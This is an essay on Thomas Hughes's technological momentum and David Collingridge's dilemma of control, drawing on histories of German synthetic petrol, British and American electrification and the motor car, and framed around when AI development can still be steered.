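# Technological Momentum, the Collingridge Dilemma and the Timing of Efforts to Steer AI

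## The question of when a technology can still be steered

Technological momentum and the Collingridge dilemma are two explanations of why a technology is easier to change early in its life than late. The American historian Thomas Hughes used the idea of momentum to explain how large technical systems, such as electricity supply, come to shape the societies that built them. The dilemma, described by the British technology policy researcher David Collingridge, is that people can control a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, control has become slow and costly. Both ideas bear on how long governments, companies and the public have to influence what developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build and how people use it.

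In 1900 Americans had registered only about 8,000 motor vehicles. A builder who preferred steam or an electric motor to a petrol engine could try it, and a wrong choice cost a workshop and a few rich customers some money. Nobody had yet laid out a suburb on the assumption that every household would drive. By the end of the century, changing the engine or limiting driving meant changing much else. Hughes's essay *Technological Momentum* (1994), reprinted in the anthology *Technology and Society* (Johnson and Wetmore, 2009), describes the opposition to environmental initiatives that threatened the petrol car in the Los Angeles region. The opponents included refiners, carmakers, trade unions, makers of small petrol-powered equipment and drivers who wanted no restrictions. Hardly any of these groups had a stake in the petrol engine in 1900.

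### Does technology shape society, or society technology?

People in Los Angeles were defending a sociotechnical system, which consists of machines together with the firms, laws, skills, money and users that make them work. Johnson and Wetmore prefer this term to "technology" because a device does nothing outside some human activity, and many human activities could not happen without devices. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counted utility managers, engineering schools, investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion as components of the electric power system, along with turbines and high-voltage lines.

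Where such a system ends is partly a matter of judgement. Hughes set the boundary according to control. If a power company strongly influenced a state regulator, he was inclined to count the regulator as part of the company's system. A regulator free of that influence belonged to the system's surroundings. The same regulator, with the same legal powers, could therefore be inside or outside the system, but it could do little to push the system in a direction its managers opposed unless it was outside.

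Scholars have long disagreed about whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change and follows its own course. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to a remark by Karl Marx, who matched the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. Hughes retells a fuller version from the historian Lynn White's 1962 study of medieval farming. Peasants who moved from the dry, sandy fields of Italy to the river valleys of northern Europe met heavy, wet soil, and they adopted a wheeled plough that could cut and turn it. The plough needed eight oxen, more than most peasants owned, so they pooled their animals and merged their land into large open fields, and a village council decided when to plough and plant. On White's account, the medieval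 manor grew out of that arrangement. White knew of many places where the heavy plough had not led to this way of farming, and he defended the sequence only as the typical one.

Social construction is the opposing view that social groups and their interests decide what form a technology takes. In its standard case, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed that sports cyclists, touring cyclists, women and elderly men in the late nineteenth century wanted different things from the bicycle, and that manufacturers responded with different designs. Nobody at the time could tell which designs would last. The contest ended when the most influential groups thought a design had solved their problems, and engineering merit alone did not decide the outcome.

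London and Chicago illustrate the same point at the scale of a city. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had one consolidated electricity system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which supplied current at 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner could use several kinds of electricity in one day. Hughes traced the difference to laws that Parliament had passed from 1882 onwards. They kept supply within the old boundaries of parishes and counties, because a local council could neither regulate nor buy a system that ran past its borders. He found no fault with British physics or British engineers, who could also buy American and German equipment.

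This is good evidence against the idea that a technology has one natural form which engineers merely uncover. It has less bearing on the determinist's other claim, that technology changes society, since even London's patchwork of companies lit streets and homes. Technical change could also leave people little choice. As alternating current spread after 1900, utilities built on direct current had to replace their generators or fail.

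Hughes thought that social construction and technological determinism were each partly right but that both left out time. In the essay that Johnson and Wetmore reprint, he argued that a system and the society around it always influence each other, but that the balance shifts as the system grows. Legislators, investors and customers have most influence over a system while it is young, and it does more to shape its surroundings once it matures. Social construction therefore describes a technology's early years well, while determinism begins to look right later on. As a system grows, it builds up what Hughes called technological momentum, a tendency to resist changes of direction.

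This apparent compromise also changes the determinist's claim. In the later stage, the pressure on society comes from both the hardware and the engineers, shareholders, officials and customers whose incomes and habits depend on it, and these people can in principle change their minds. The shift is also one of degree. The makers of the first bicycles were already limited by the strength of steel and of human legs, and Hughes ended his essay by reminding readers that momentum "is not irresistible".

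### A historian and an adviser

Hughes (1923–2014) trained as an engineer before earning a doctorate in European history. At the University of Virginia, he took a course in power-plant design from a professor who taught that a plant must work as a unit and that its designers must consider finance and politics as well as physics. The memorial essays in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes* trace his later career, including his move to the University of Pennsylvania in 1973 and *Networks of Power* (1983), his comparative history of electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany. He had already used the term "technological momentum" in the title of a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. He also supported Bijker and Pinch's work on social construction, though he later criticized it.

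Collingridge worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, in Birmingham, and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he wanted people whom decision-makers usually ignore to have some influence over the direction of technology, at the expense of the established interests that normally set it. Some writers call him a historian of science, as in the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, but the description fits this purpose poorly. He studied how a government or a firm should choose when it cannot know what a technology will do. He recommended practical measures, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

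Hughes and Collingridge therefore had different tasks, and evidence for one's claims does not automatically support the other's. Hughes could look back at an American utility holding company founded in 1905, see that by the 1920s it rivalled a large railway in capital and political influence, and explain how it got there. Collingridge was writing for someone in 1905, who does not know whether the new company will matter at all. A history of systems that became hard to change can support Hughes without showing that their harms were unforeseeable, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. There is also a selection problem, because Hughes drew his conclusions from systems that became large, and many young technologies never gain any momentum.

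### Two early statements of the timing problem

The American political theorist Langdon Winner also worried about timing. In 1980, the year of Collingridge's book, he compared new technologies to laws and the founding of states, because each sets a framework within which later generations have to live. Winner (1980) wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technique. He argued that equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices in place, and for practical purposes the flexibility is gone. He separated the decision whether to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features. California's mechanical tomato harvester illustrates both. It cost more than $50,000, which suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600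 in 1973. Engineers later added electronic sorters, which again altered the balance of wealth and power in the industry.

Winner's own examples suggest that he put the point too strongly. He described how disabled Americans in the 1970s drew attention to the buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out, and how designers were by then rebuilding many of these. Pavements are about as fixed in equipment and habit as anything a society owns. They could still be changed, although doing so had become expensive and it took an organised movement to make others pay for it.

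Twenty years before Winner, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), described a much faster version of the problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine may in principle remain open to human criticism and yet work so quickly that the criticism comes too late to be useful. He had in mind programs that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had written them. His plainest example is a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

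Wiener saw that the power to intervene is not enough. He compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he has no sense of his body's position. Collingridge's decision-maker is in much the same state early in a technology's life, able to act but without the information that would tell him how. For Winner and Collingridge, the delay lasts years or decades, while other people build their lives around the technology. Wiener's problem can arise without anyone having adapted to the machine, because it finishes before its operator understands what it is doing. The operator may have a working switch and not know that he should use it.

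### What steering means

From here on, to steer a technology means to change its design, its uses, its ownership or its pace. One can change without the others. American carmakers shifted to smaller and cleaner designs after 1970, while Americans went on driving. Some countries let doctors prescribe thalidomide but forbid it to women who are or could become pregnant, which restricts the drug's use without changing the drug. In 1935 Congress barred electricity holding companies from combining utilities that were not physically adjacent. This changed the industry's ownership long after engineers had settled most of its design, including alternating current and the regional grid. As for pace, Johnson and Wetmore mention that countries have used politics, and sometimes war, to try to keep others from acquiring nuclear weapons.

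A window is the period in which the people able to change a given feature of a technology will accept what changing it requires. It can close while change is still physically possible, because those people no longer think the change is worthwhile, and it can reopen if what the change requires, or their view of it, shifts. Detroit's manufacturers, for example, had opposed fuel-economy standards, but after the 1973 oil embargo their customers began to buy small imported cars, and staying the same became more expensive.

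Each feature of a technology has its own costs and its own set of people who can change it, so one technology may have several windows at once. Winner made a similar point at the end of his essay in the *Daedalus* issue *Modern Technology* (1980), where he wrote that some aspects of a single transport or communication system may be flexible while others are completely intractable.

AI also has parts that people can change separately. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends more on a very large set of numbers, called weights, than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on large amounts of text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers or on tasks with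 checkable results. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. A company may offer it as a chatbot, sell access to firms that build it into their own products, or let it carry out tasks with software tools. Some developers also publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The computing infrastructure consists of the specialised chips that train and run models, the data centres that house the chips, and the electricity and networks that serve them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its developer can replace it with a newer one while the data centre, the customers' software and users' habits stay largely the same.

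## Technological momentum: how systems become hard to redirect

Hughes worked on the idea of technological momentum for 25 years and changed his mind about what can have it. In 1969 he wrote about the momentum of a single technology, the German process for making petrol from coal. By 1983, in *Networks of Power*, he meant the momentum of a whole sociotechnical system. He wanted to explain why a firm with several options kept choosing the one that suited its existing plant and staff, and the German case is still the clearest example.

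### From ammonia to petrol

In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, the chemical company IG Farben signed a contract to supply his government with synthetic petrol. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later cited the contract as evidence of a conspiracy, but the tribunal did not uphold the charge. In his 1969 article, *Technological Momentum in History*, Hughes wanted to add a cause that he thought historians usually ignored, rather than refute the charge, and he looked for it in the two decades before the contract (Shields, 2007, *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*).

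In 1913 the chemical firm BASF, which later became part of IG Farben, began making ammonia on an industrial scale. Its Haber-Bosch process combines nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high temperature and very high pressure. Ammonia is a raw material for both fertiliser and explosives, so the First World War greatly increased demand, and in 1917 BASF opened a large new works at Leuna, in central Germany. To run such a plant, engineers had to know the chemistry and also build vessels that could withstand hot hydrogen under pressure, control the heat inside them and find catalysts that lasted.

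After the war BASF sold ammonia for peaceful purposes. According to Hughes, this did not fully occupy the chemists and engineers, who looked for other uses for the techniques they had mastered. They began producing methanol in 1923, also at high pressure, and then turned to coal. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist in Hanover, had patented the idea of making liquid fuel by adding hydrogen to coal under pressure, and Matthias Pier of BASF found a way to do it on an industrial scale. BASF's own chronology, *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*, lists coal hydrogenation as the next large high-pressure synthesis after ammonia and methanol. The first tank car of petrol left Leuna in 1927.

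Hughes divided the momentum behind this sequence into a drive to produce and a drive to create. Managers, many of them technical men who regarded hydrogenation as their own, had an expensive plant to keep running. The chemists and engineers had a rare skill and wanted new problems to apply it to.

*Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) ranks high-pressure hydrogenation as the most advanced of the several ways Germans turned coal into petroleum. The process worked, but according to *The Magnifying Glass*, an essay from the Berlin cultural institution HKW, its cost nearly ended the project. In late 1929 IG Farben's large Leuna plant was producing 70,000 tons of petrol a year, which disappointed the company's executives. Output reached 100,000 tons by 1931, but by then the depression had ruined the market. IG Farben struggled to sell the petrol,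 and the new Nazi government wanted fuel for its army. Hughes concluded that the technology "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it" and so contributed to its decision to cooperate with the Nazis.

Momentum helps explain why a chemical company had a petrol plant to rescue at all. It is not needed to explain the signature in 1933, because any company with a loss-making plant has an ordinary commercial motive to accept guaranteed sales. Momentum also does not settle the politics. Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch were both senior executives with an interest in the same technology, yet Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, describes Bosch as an opponent of the Nazis and Krauch as a man whom they recruited for their expansionist plans. Nor did the process require a dictatorship as its customer. From 1929 IG Farben shared its patents with an American partner, which built a hydrogenation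 plant in Louisiana to refine the residues of crude oil.

Hayes calls Hughes's article "path-breaking" but regards his own later history of IG Farben as superseding it. He cites evidence that the company had not recovered its fuel costs by 1945. If so, the commitment lasted almost two decades without paying for itself. A technology can therefore have momentum despite being a commercial failure. The failure may even strengthen the commitment, because managers look for a customer who will help them recover what they have spent.

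### How a system grows

In his later work, Hughes placed momentum near the end of a longer sequence. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, summarise the sequence as invention and development, technology transfer, growth, momentum and style. The phases overlap and need not occur in that order.

Thomas Edison is Hughes's main example of invention and development. Edison designed a lighting system whose lamp had to suit its generator and wiring, and he had to find engineers and investors to build it. Technology transfer means taking a system to another place, which usually requires altering it. In his 1991 essay, Hughes borrowed an example from the economic historian Louis Hunter. The steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton tried to use his Hudson River design on the Mississippi, which was shallow, muddy and full of sandbars. His boats had long, narrow hulls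 that sat deep in the water, and efficient engines that condensed their steam. Within a few years, builders who knew the river had replaced his design with broad, shallow boats. Their lighter engines burned more fuel, but this mattered little because wood was cheap there.

During growth, a system gains customers, territory and uses. It acquires momentum as past investments and decisions narrow the choices its managers will consider. Style is the local character a system takes on from geography, law and the economy. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview with American Heritage, Hughes gave the example of the small European car of the 1950s, which suited countries with expensive petrol and a tax on horsepower. Style fits awkwardly at the end of the list because local conditions can influence a design from the start, as they did on the Mississippi.

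Hughes called the people who make all these parts work together "system builders". Inventors tend to lead at first, and engineers, managers and financiers take over as the system grows. System builders have to deal with money and institutions as well as machines. The American inventor Elmer Sperry, for example, rarely found an established manufacturer that would give up a product line it had invested in and make something new, so he often had to create a company along with the device.

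Much of a system builder's work is finding and correcting reverse salients, components that lag behind the rest of a system and hold back its growth. Hughes took the phrase from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, in which a bulge in the French line endangered the front around it. The history of Sperry's gyrocompass shows how such a lag arises. During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and later installed electric motors and lights. Iron and electric currents both disturb a magnetic compass, so a long-trusted instrument became unreliable. Better guns made the problem worse because compass errors mattered more at long range. By the eve of the First World War, Sperry and several rivals had built compasses that used the earth's rotation instead of magnetism.

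Correcting a reverse salient usually strengthens the system that produced it. Hughes called inventions that do this conservative, in contrast to radical inventions, which start new systems. In *Networks of Power* he argued that electricity systems got much of their drive from the way these problems kept arising and being solved. Engineers can therefore add to a system's momentum just by working on its problems, even if they have no wish to defend it. Sometimes no repair within the system is good enough. Edison's direct current was expensive to send over long distances, and the remedy was alternating current, which began as a competing system.

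### Mass, velocity and direction

In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and it has a direction. Hughes applied these terms to technological systems. In 1983 he defined mass as machines, structures and other physical artefacts, and in *The Evolution of Large Technological Systems* (1987) he added organisations. Velocity was the system's rate of growth, and direction was its goals, which people have to define when the system is young and tend to inherit once it is old.

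The comparison with physical momentum fails for a system that has stopped growing. Its velocity is zero, so it literally has no momentum, yet it may be among the hardest systems to change. Its resistance is closer to inertia, the tendency of a massive object to resist a push. Hughes used both words without distinguishing them. The chemists and managers at Leuna showed momentum when they went looking for the next process, while a town council content with its small power station could keep it simply by refusing a merger, which is inertia. Anyone who wants to redirect a system needs to know which kind of resistance they face, because withholding money may stop an expansion but will not remove equipment that people already use.

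*Technological Momentum* (1994) names four sources of momentum: acquired skill and knowledge, very large physical structures, special-purpose machines and processes, and organisational bureaucracy. Structures and special-purpose machines tie up capital, because a hydrogenation vessel or a turbine is worth little in any other use. An owner who would never build such equipment again may still run it as long as income covers running costs. Large structures also attract new projects. Hughes compared the dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to a magnetic field that attracted plans suited to its characteristics.

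Skill has a similar double effect. Staff who spent years learning one kind of equipment lose part of their value if their employer changes it. They also take what they know into neighbouring fields, as American railway engineers did when cities began to build rail transport systems. Organisations add routines that leave little room for unfamiliar ideas. In the *American Heritage* interview, Hughes described a friend, a major inventor, whose large employer encouraged him to leave and then paid for him to set up his own workshop so he could work without the firm's bureaucracy.

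These sources reinforce one another, as the engineer Oskar von Miller saw in Bavaria shortly before the First World War. He wanted a single high-voltage network for the whole state, powered by rivers from the Alps. Meanwhile, new local utilities were opening, each with the voltage, frequency and type of current that its engineers preferred. In *Managing Change*, a conference essay from the 1970s, Hughes described what followed. The utilities bought equipment that suited only their own kind of supply, and their technicians grew attached to the machines they knew. Manufacturers made a business of custom-built generators and transformers. Local politicians who preferred small utilities were natural allies for all of them. A reformer who replaced only the generators would have left these groups with reasons to oppose him or undo the change. Hughes had this in mind when he wrote that if someone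 changes only the technical components, they "may snap back into their earlier shape".

### London, Chicago and the British Grid

Hughes's fullest case study was of electric power. A utility needs enough generating capacity for its busiest hour, so some of it stands idle for the rest of the day. Households want light in the evening, while factories and trams need most of their power at other times. A company that serves all of them over a large area can keep its generators busier and sell power more cheaply. Samuel Insull ran Chicago's consolidated system this way, and he was among the American utility magnates who accepted state regulation in return for a monopoly over a wide territory.

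London's many generating stations had an average capacity of little more than 5,000 kilowatts. They used 10 frequencies, 32 voltages for transmission and 24 for distribution. Idle capacity made their power expensive, and Londoners used little of it compared with people in other large cities. Hughes summed up the contrast in two chapter titles of *Networks of power*, "Chicago: The Dominance of Technology" and "London: The Primacy of Politics". The titles overstate the difference, since Insull's monopoly was as much a political arrangement as London's fragmented system.

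In the 1880s Parliament could still have fairly easily amended the laws that kept electricity suppliers within local boundaries, because there was little equipment to replace. By the early 1900s many local authorities had invested in their own power stations, or in gas lighting that electricity threatened, and those investments now depended on the boundaries. In 1904 the consulting engineer Charles Merz supported a bill to give London a coordinated system. The local authorities had enough allies in Parliament to defeat it, so the promoters never obtained the right to lay cables along public streets. By 1916 Britain had 327 local authorities and 230 private companies supplying electricity.

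Merz tried again in 1917 with a government report arguing that Britain could not compete with other industrial nations unless it organised electricity supply over large areas. Parliament responded in 1919 by setting up a body of commissioners, but it gave them no power to compel anyone, and their attempts at persuasion had limited success. In the mid-1920s Merz's firm told a new committee on the question that a national network would cut the cost of generating electricity by 42 per cent between 1925 and 1932. In 1926 Parliament finally created a central board to build and run the network, which Merz named the Grid.

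Some of the differences between London's electricity systems then turned out to matter very little, because engineers could connect districts with different voltages through transformers and feed the remaining pockets of direct current through converters. Differences in frequency were much harder to handle. The board chose 50 cycles per second because most British plant already used it, as did most of Europe, where British manufacturers hoped to sell equipment. That decision meant converting hundreds of generators, hundreds of thousands of motors and the supply of almost half a million customers.

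Many of them were in north-east England, where Merz had helped to build one of the most efficient regional systems in the world. It ran at 40 cycles. The government had first estimated that conversion would cost £10.5 million for the whole country, but by 1930 the estimate for the north-east alone was £9 million. Suppliers and large industrial customers there objected that the government's loan would not cover the disruption to their work, and that a region with such cheap power had little to gain from the Grid. A member of Merz's own firm advised against going ahead. The depression ended the deadlock, because the government could now treat the conversion as work for the unemployed and pay for part of it with unemployment grants.

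Early rules can thus become as hard to change as early machines. Over forty years, people installed cables and motors and organised municipal accounts to fit the laws of the 1880s, so when Parliament changed its mind, it had to pay for new equipment as well as pass a new law. Regulating a technology early is therefore not a sure way to escape momentum. An early rule may be effective because people build around it, but if the rule is a poor one, they will have built around a mistake. The British rules were less clearly a mistake than the engineers believed. Voters and councillors valued local control, and electricity was expensive partly because they kept it.

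### Momentum without autonomy

The end of the 1969 article gives the impression that an outside force was pushing IG Farben along. In 1974 the historian Eugene Ferguson read Hughes as describing a technology whose own logic leads to a determined outcome. Hughes later rejected that idea, writing in 1987 that technological systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". He thought the power companies of the 1920s and 1930s only appeared to run themselves.

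Hughes believed that redirecting a large system usually takes a strong shock from outside. He thought only an event on the scale of the Great Depression could break or deflect the power that the utility holding company EBASCO had by the 1920s. *American Genesis* (1989) gives further examples: petrol shortages changed the design of cars, the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 set back nuclear power, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 diverted the American programme of crewed space flight.

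Britain's experience suggests that a shock alone does little to redirect a system. The First World War made people more willing to listen to Merz, but it led only to the weak act of 1919. The decisive law came in peacetime, after he and others had campaigned for two decades, and the depression then helped secure funding for a conversion that engineers had already planned. Sovacool and colleagues mention another way a system can change course, in which social and regulatory movements combine with technical change. They also add reconfiguration, contestation and decline to Hughes's list of phases.

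### Is momentum a useful concept?

The environmental historian Uekötter (2022), in *Let's Talk about Momentum*, thinks Hughes came "perilously close to a circular argument", because growth generates momentum and momentum generates more growth. A related worry is hindsight, since a historian who already knows the outcome can always say that a system had momentum if it kept its course and too little if it changed course.

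Hughes can avoid circular reasoning if people can identify the sources of momentum before they know the outcome. Von Miller did this shortly before the First World War, when he told Bavarian legislators that the growing variety of local systems could soon make a regional network impossible. He was right about who would resist but too pessimistic about the result. The Bavarian parliament authorised his network in 1918, it was carrying power by 1924, and Britain managed a similar change even later. Von Miller also had a project to sell, and people who want a quick decision have a reason to say that time is running out. His case supports using momentum to predict that change will become more expensive and which groups will oppose it, but it gives much less support to predictions that change will become impossible by a certain date.

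Momentum also has no unit of measurement. Even in 1994, Hughes declined to define the term strictly and said he would define it through examples. Shields tries to make it more exact with a "momentum profile", in which an analyst asks how much momentum a system has compared with similar systems and with its own past, which goals it serves, and which forces are strengthening or weakening it. His profile of American air travel in the 2000s describes large but roughly constant momentum, strong passenger demand, and rising costs for fuel, health care and security. A profile organizes the evidence, but two careful analysts could still disagree about whether the momentum was large.

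Money is a better measure, provided that the analyst first specifies which change is being priced. British engineers could estimate the cost of converting the north-east to 50 cycles, even though their estimates rose sharply. In the same years, joining districts with different voltages was routine. A single figure for the momentum of British electricity supply would have hidden this difference, which was what the planners most needed to know. The lack of a unit is therefore a weakness for anyone ranking whole technologies by how fixed they are, but it matters less to someone who wants to change one feature and can ask what that would cost and who would have to pay.

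Hughes's choice of cases is harder to defend. Sovacool and colleagues warn that theories of large technical systems may overemphasise successful coordination and neglect conflict and failure. By Shields's count, Hughes applied the concept of momentum to only two extended histories, German hydrogenation and electric power. Neither was a simple success, since Leuna's petrol lost money and London's electricity supply lagged behind Chicago's for decades, but in both cases people had built something very large. Hughes did not study a comparable group of technologies that attracted capital and trained staff and then collapsed, or that governments easily redirected.

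His best defence is that the claim is conditional. He argued that systems become harder to redirect if they grow, without saying how many will. The missing cases would still matter, because a few large systems that changed course easily would count against even this narrower claim.

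## The Collingridge dilemma, premise by premise

Collingridge argued that people usually do not know from the start what harm a technology will do. If they did, momentum would matter much less, because they could change the technology while it was still small.

### The argument

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge set two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. When a technology is new, people know too little about its consequences "to warrant controlling its development", and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

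*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 the car was still easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life.

The argument has four premises:

1. To control a technology well, people need to know what harm it does or will do.
2. They gain that knowledge mainly from the technology's wide use.
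3. Wide use brings entrenchment, in which other technologies, firms and habits adjust to the technology, so that changing it means changing them too.
4. Entrenchment makes control slow and costly.

Efforts to control a technology therefore come either too early, before anyone knows what to correct, or too late, when correction takes years and a great deal of money.

Collingridge never stated the argument formally, and Croy offers two reconstructions. In one, early control is impossible and late control is not feasible. But Collingridge thought that early control was possible and that people lacked a good enough reason to choose one intervention over another. Croy's other version is closer to his view. In it, people can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them, but prediction is unreliable, and by the time people react, the technology has become too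 rigid to control.

The word "warrant" also makes this claim weaker than a more popular line from the same book, in which Collingridge wrote that the need for change "cannot be foreseen" while change is easy. A carmaker in 1908 might well have guessed that exhaust fumes would annoy people and still have lacked grounds to redesign the engine. How much evidence is enough depends on how burdensome the intervention is, so a minor precaution needs less than a ban.

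### Obstacles besides ignorance

Collingridge thought several other things make control difficult, and entrenchment is the best known. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Entrenchment raises what Collingridge called the control cost, the cost of applying a remedy after a decision has proved mistaken.

Competition between firms, countries or regional blocs is another obstacle. Genus and Stirling explain that rivals can become so sure one technology will prevail that they compete to improve it and few explore alternatives. Influential people can stop asking whether the technology is a good idea while it is still new and easy to change.

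Collingridge used "dogmatism" to mean the ways in which people with a stake in a technology avoid criticism of it. He blamed scientific experts in particular. He thought they tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commission their work. Richer interests can hire far more expertise than others, and official secrecy protects important facts from challenge. One or two people may also dominate a field. In the 1930s Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

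The last obstacle is scale. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Large units may produce more cheaply once they are running, but if building them was a mistake, society finds out late and correcting it is expensive.

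Competition and dogmatism do not fit neatly into the four premises. Either can prevent people from correcting a technology even when few use it and altering it would cost little. Dogmatism can also delay the knowledge itself. Widespread exposure to lead gave scientists plenty to study, but independent researchers still had to do the work, and regulators had to listen to them. Part of the ignorance that Collingridge described therefore results from how a society funds research and who may question it.

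### The hedging circle

Collingridge's account of electricity planning shows how planners can make a mistake and never find out, a process he called the hedging circle. Genus and Stirling describe its parts, and an example with invented numbers shows how they fit together.

Suppose customers now use 100 units of electricity and a large power station takes ten years to plan and build. The planners have to guess demand a decade ahead, and reasonable guesses range from 110 to 130 units. They think of error mainly as supplying too little, because blackouts bring immediate blame and a surplus does not. So they plan for 130 units.

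The industry relies on one main technology, the large central station, so a generous forecast leads it to order more of them. When the stations open, the utility has plenty of electricity to sell. Households put in electric heating, factories buy electrical machinery, and demand climbs to 128 units. The forecast now looks accurate. Customers also depend on electricity more than they did, which makes a shortage seem even worse and gives planners another reason to forecast generously next time.

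If the planners had built for 115 units and spent the difference on insulation and efficient appliances, demand might have settled near 115, and that forecast would have looked accurate too. They therefore cannot tell from actual demand which plan was better. Expansion seems to have the lower cost of error because the planners count the cost of too little supply but overlook the cost of building too much of one kind.

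The circle challenges the premise that people learn about harm from wide use. That premise assumes that experience will show when a decision was bad, but here experience seems to show that it was good. People may never learn of the harm unless somebody compares the plan with an alternative that nobody built. The circle depends on customers responding, though. If they do not, the new stations stand idle and everyone can see the surplus, but only after the utility has spent the money.

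### When people can foresee harm

A new technology is rarely new in every part. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many risks come from flows of energy and material that scientists already understand, such as the pollutants from burning a fuel or the waste from a factory. An engineer can roughly predict what will be in the exhaust of an unfamiliar engine. The article attributes most of the major successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the previous forty years to cases where the way a technology caused harm was familiar, even if the technology itself was new.

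Its examples include cars, which Collingridge used to make the opposite point. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate how a technology does harm from how much harm it does. People can use chemistry to work out what comes out of an exhaust pipe, but nobody in 1908 could have used it to predict how many cars there would be. Regulators often need to know both, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that advocates of control tend to lose the first round or two and then win as the number of vehicles or factories grows. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made anyone clean them up. Familiar mechanisms therefore weaken the claim that people must wait for wide use to learn about a harm, but they do not guarantee that anyone will act sooner.

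Other effects are much harder to predict. Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, in *Beyond checklists*, contrast "hard" impacts such as pollution and unemployment, where analysts can quantify the risk, with "soft" impacts on people's norms, relationships and identities. Their main case is telecare, which lets health workers monitor and advise patients from a distance. Some doctors had no objection to how the equipment worked but refused it because it passed part of their responsibility to a telecare centre. Telecare also had unplanned benefits. Because nurses could not see their patients, they could not judge them hastily by their appearance. Over a longer period, the contraceptive pill separated sex from procreation and so contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships, an effect that no clinical trial of the pill could have shown.

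People still learn about effects like these mainly through wide use of a technology. Such effects also complicate the idea of learning about harm, because a technology can change the values by which people judge it. Later generations may disagree with the first users about which effects were bad.

Some researchers try to learn about a technology's effects sooner. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes one way out of the dilemma: predict as early as possible what could follow if governments regulate a technology or leave it alone. People were debating how driverless cars should behave in unavoidable crashes while companies were still testing the cars. Such work can raise a question early, but it cannot show that the question will be the most important one.

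Foresight is a matter of degree, as Croy argues by comparing the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990. Nobody in 1990 could foresee every effect of electric cars, but forecasters could do far better than those in 1908 because they could draw on eight decades of experience with cars. Collingridge gave no test for when a technology counts as new, and Liebert and Schmidt complain that he was not very specific about "early" and "late" either.

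Following Collingridge's own advice requires some ability to predict. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply, and accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive. Croy replies that nobody can decide how much to pay for it without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Collingridge thought that one could judge flexibility from the system alone. This is reasonable for comparing two options, since a planner can see that one takes two years to build and the other ten, but the planner still has to predict mistakes to decide what the eight-year difference is worth.

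### How far wide use entrenches a technology

Wide use and entrenchment often go together, but either can occur without the other. Millions of patients may take a drug and still switch to another within months if a good alternative exists, because little else has adjusted to the drug. A nuclear power station is entrenched before it sells any electricity, because it has already tied up capital and specialised staff. British customers depended on both the voltage and the frequency of their electricity, but only the frequency was hard to change.

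How hard a feature is to change depends on how many other things have adjusted to it and how hard they are to adapt again. When a technology comes in small units that are quick to build, people can learn from experience before much has adjusted. Large projects require people to commit before they have that experience. Collingridge took much of his evidence from large projects, nuclear power in particular, where the dilemma is at its worst.

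Control can also become cheaper with time. Engineers go on improving a remedy while regulators and companies argue about whether it is feasible, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that this makes it easier to win the case for controls at moderate cost. Entrenchment raises the cost of control, though, so whether the cost rises or falls overall depends on the technology.

### Futility or tension?

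Let K be the date by which people know enough about a harm to justify a remedy, and let C be the date after which the remedy is too burdensome for those able to apply it to accept. There is a window for informed control if K comes before C. On a strict reading of the dilemma, K always comes after C, so informed control never happens. On a moderate reading, the conditions that make K come sooner also tend to make C come sooner, so the window is often short and sometimes absent. Evidence of a serious harm also moves C later, because voters and firms will accept a greater burden to stop it.

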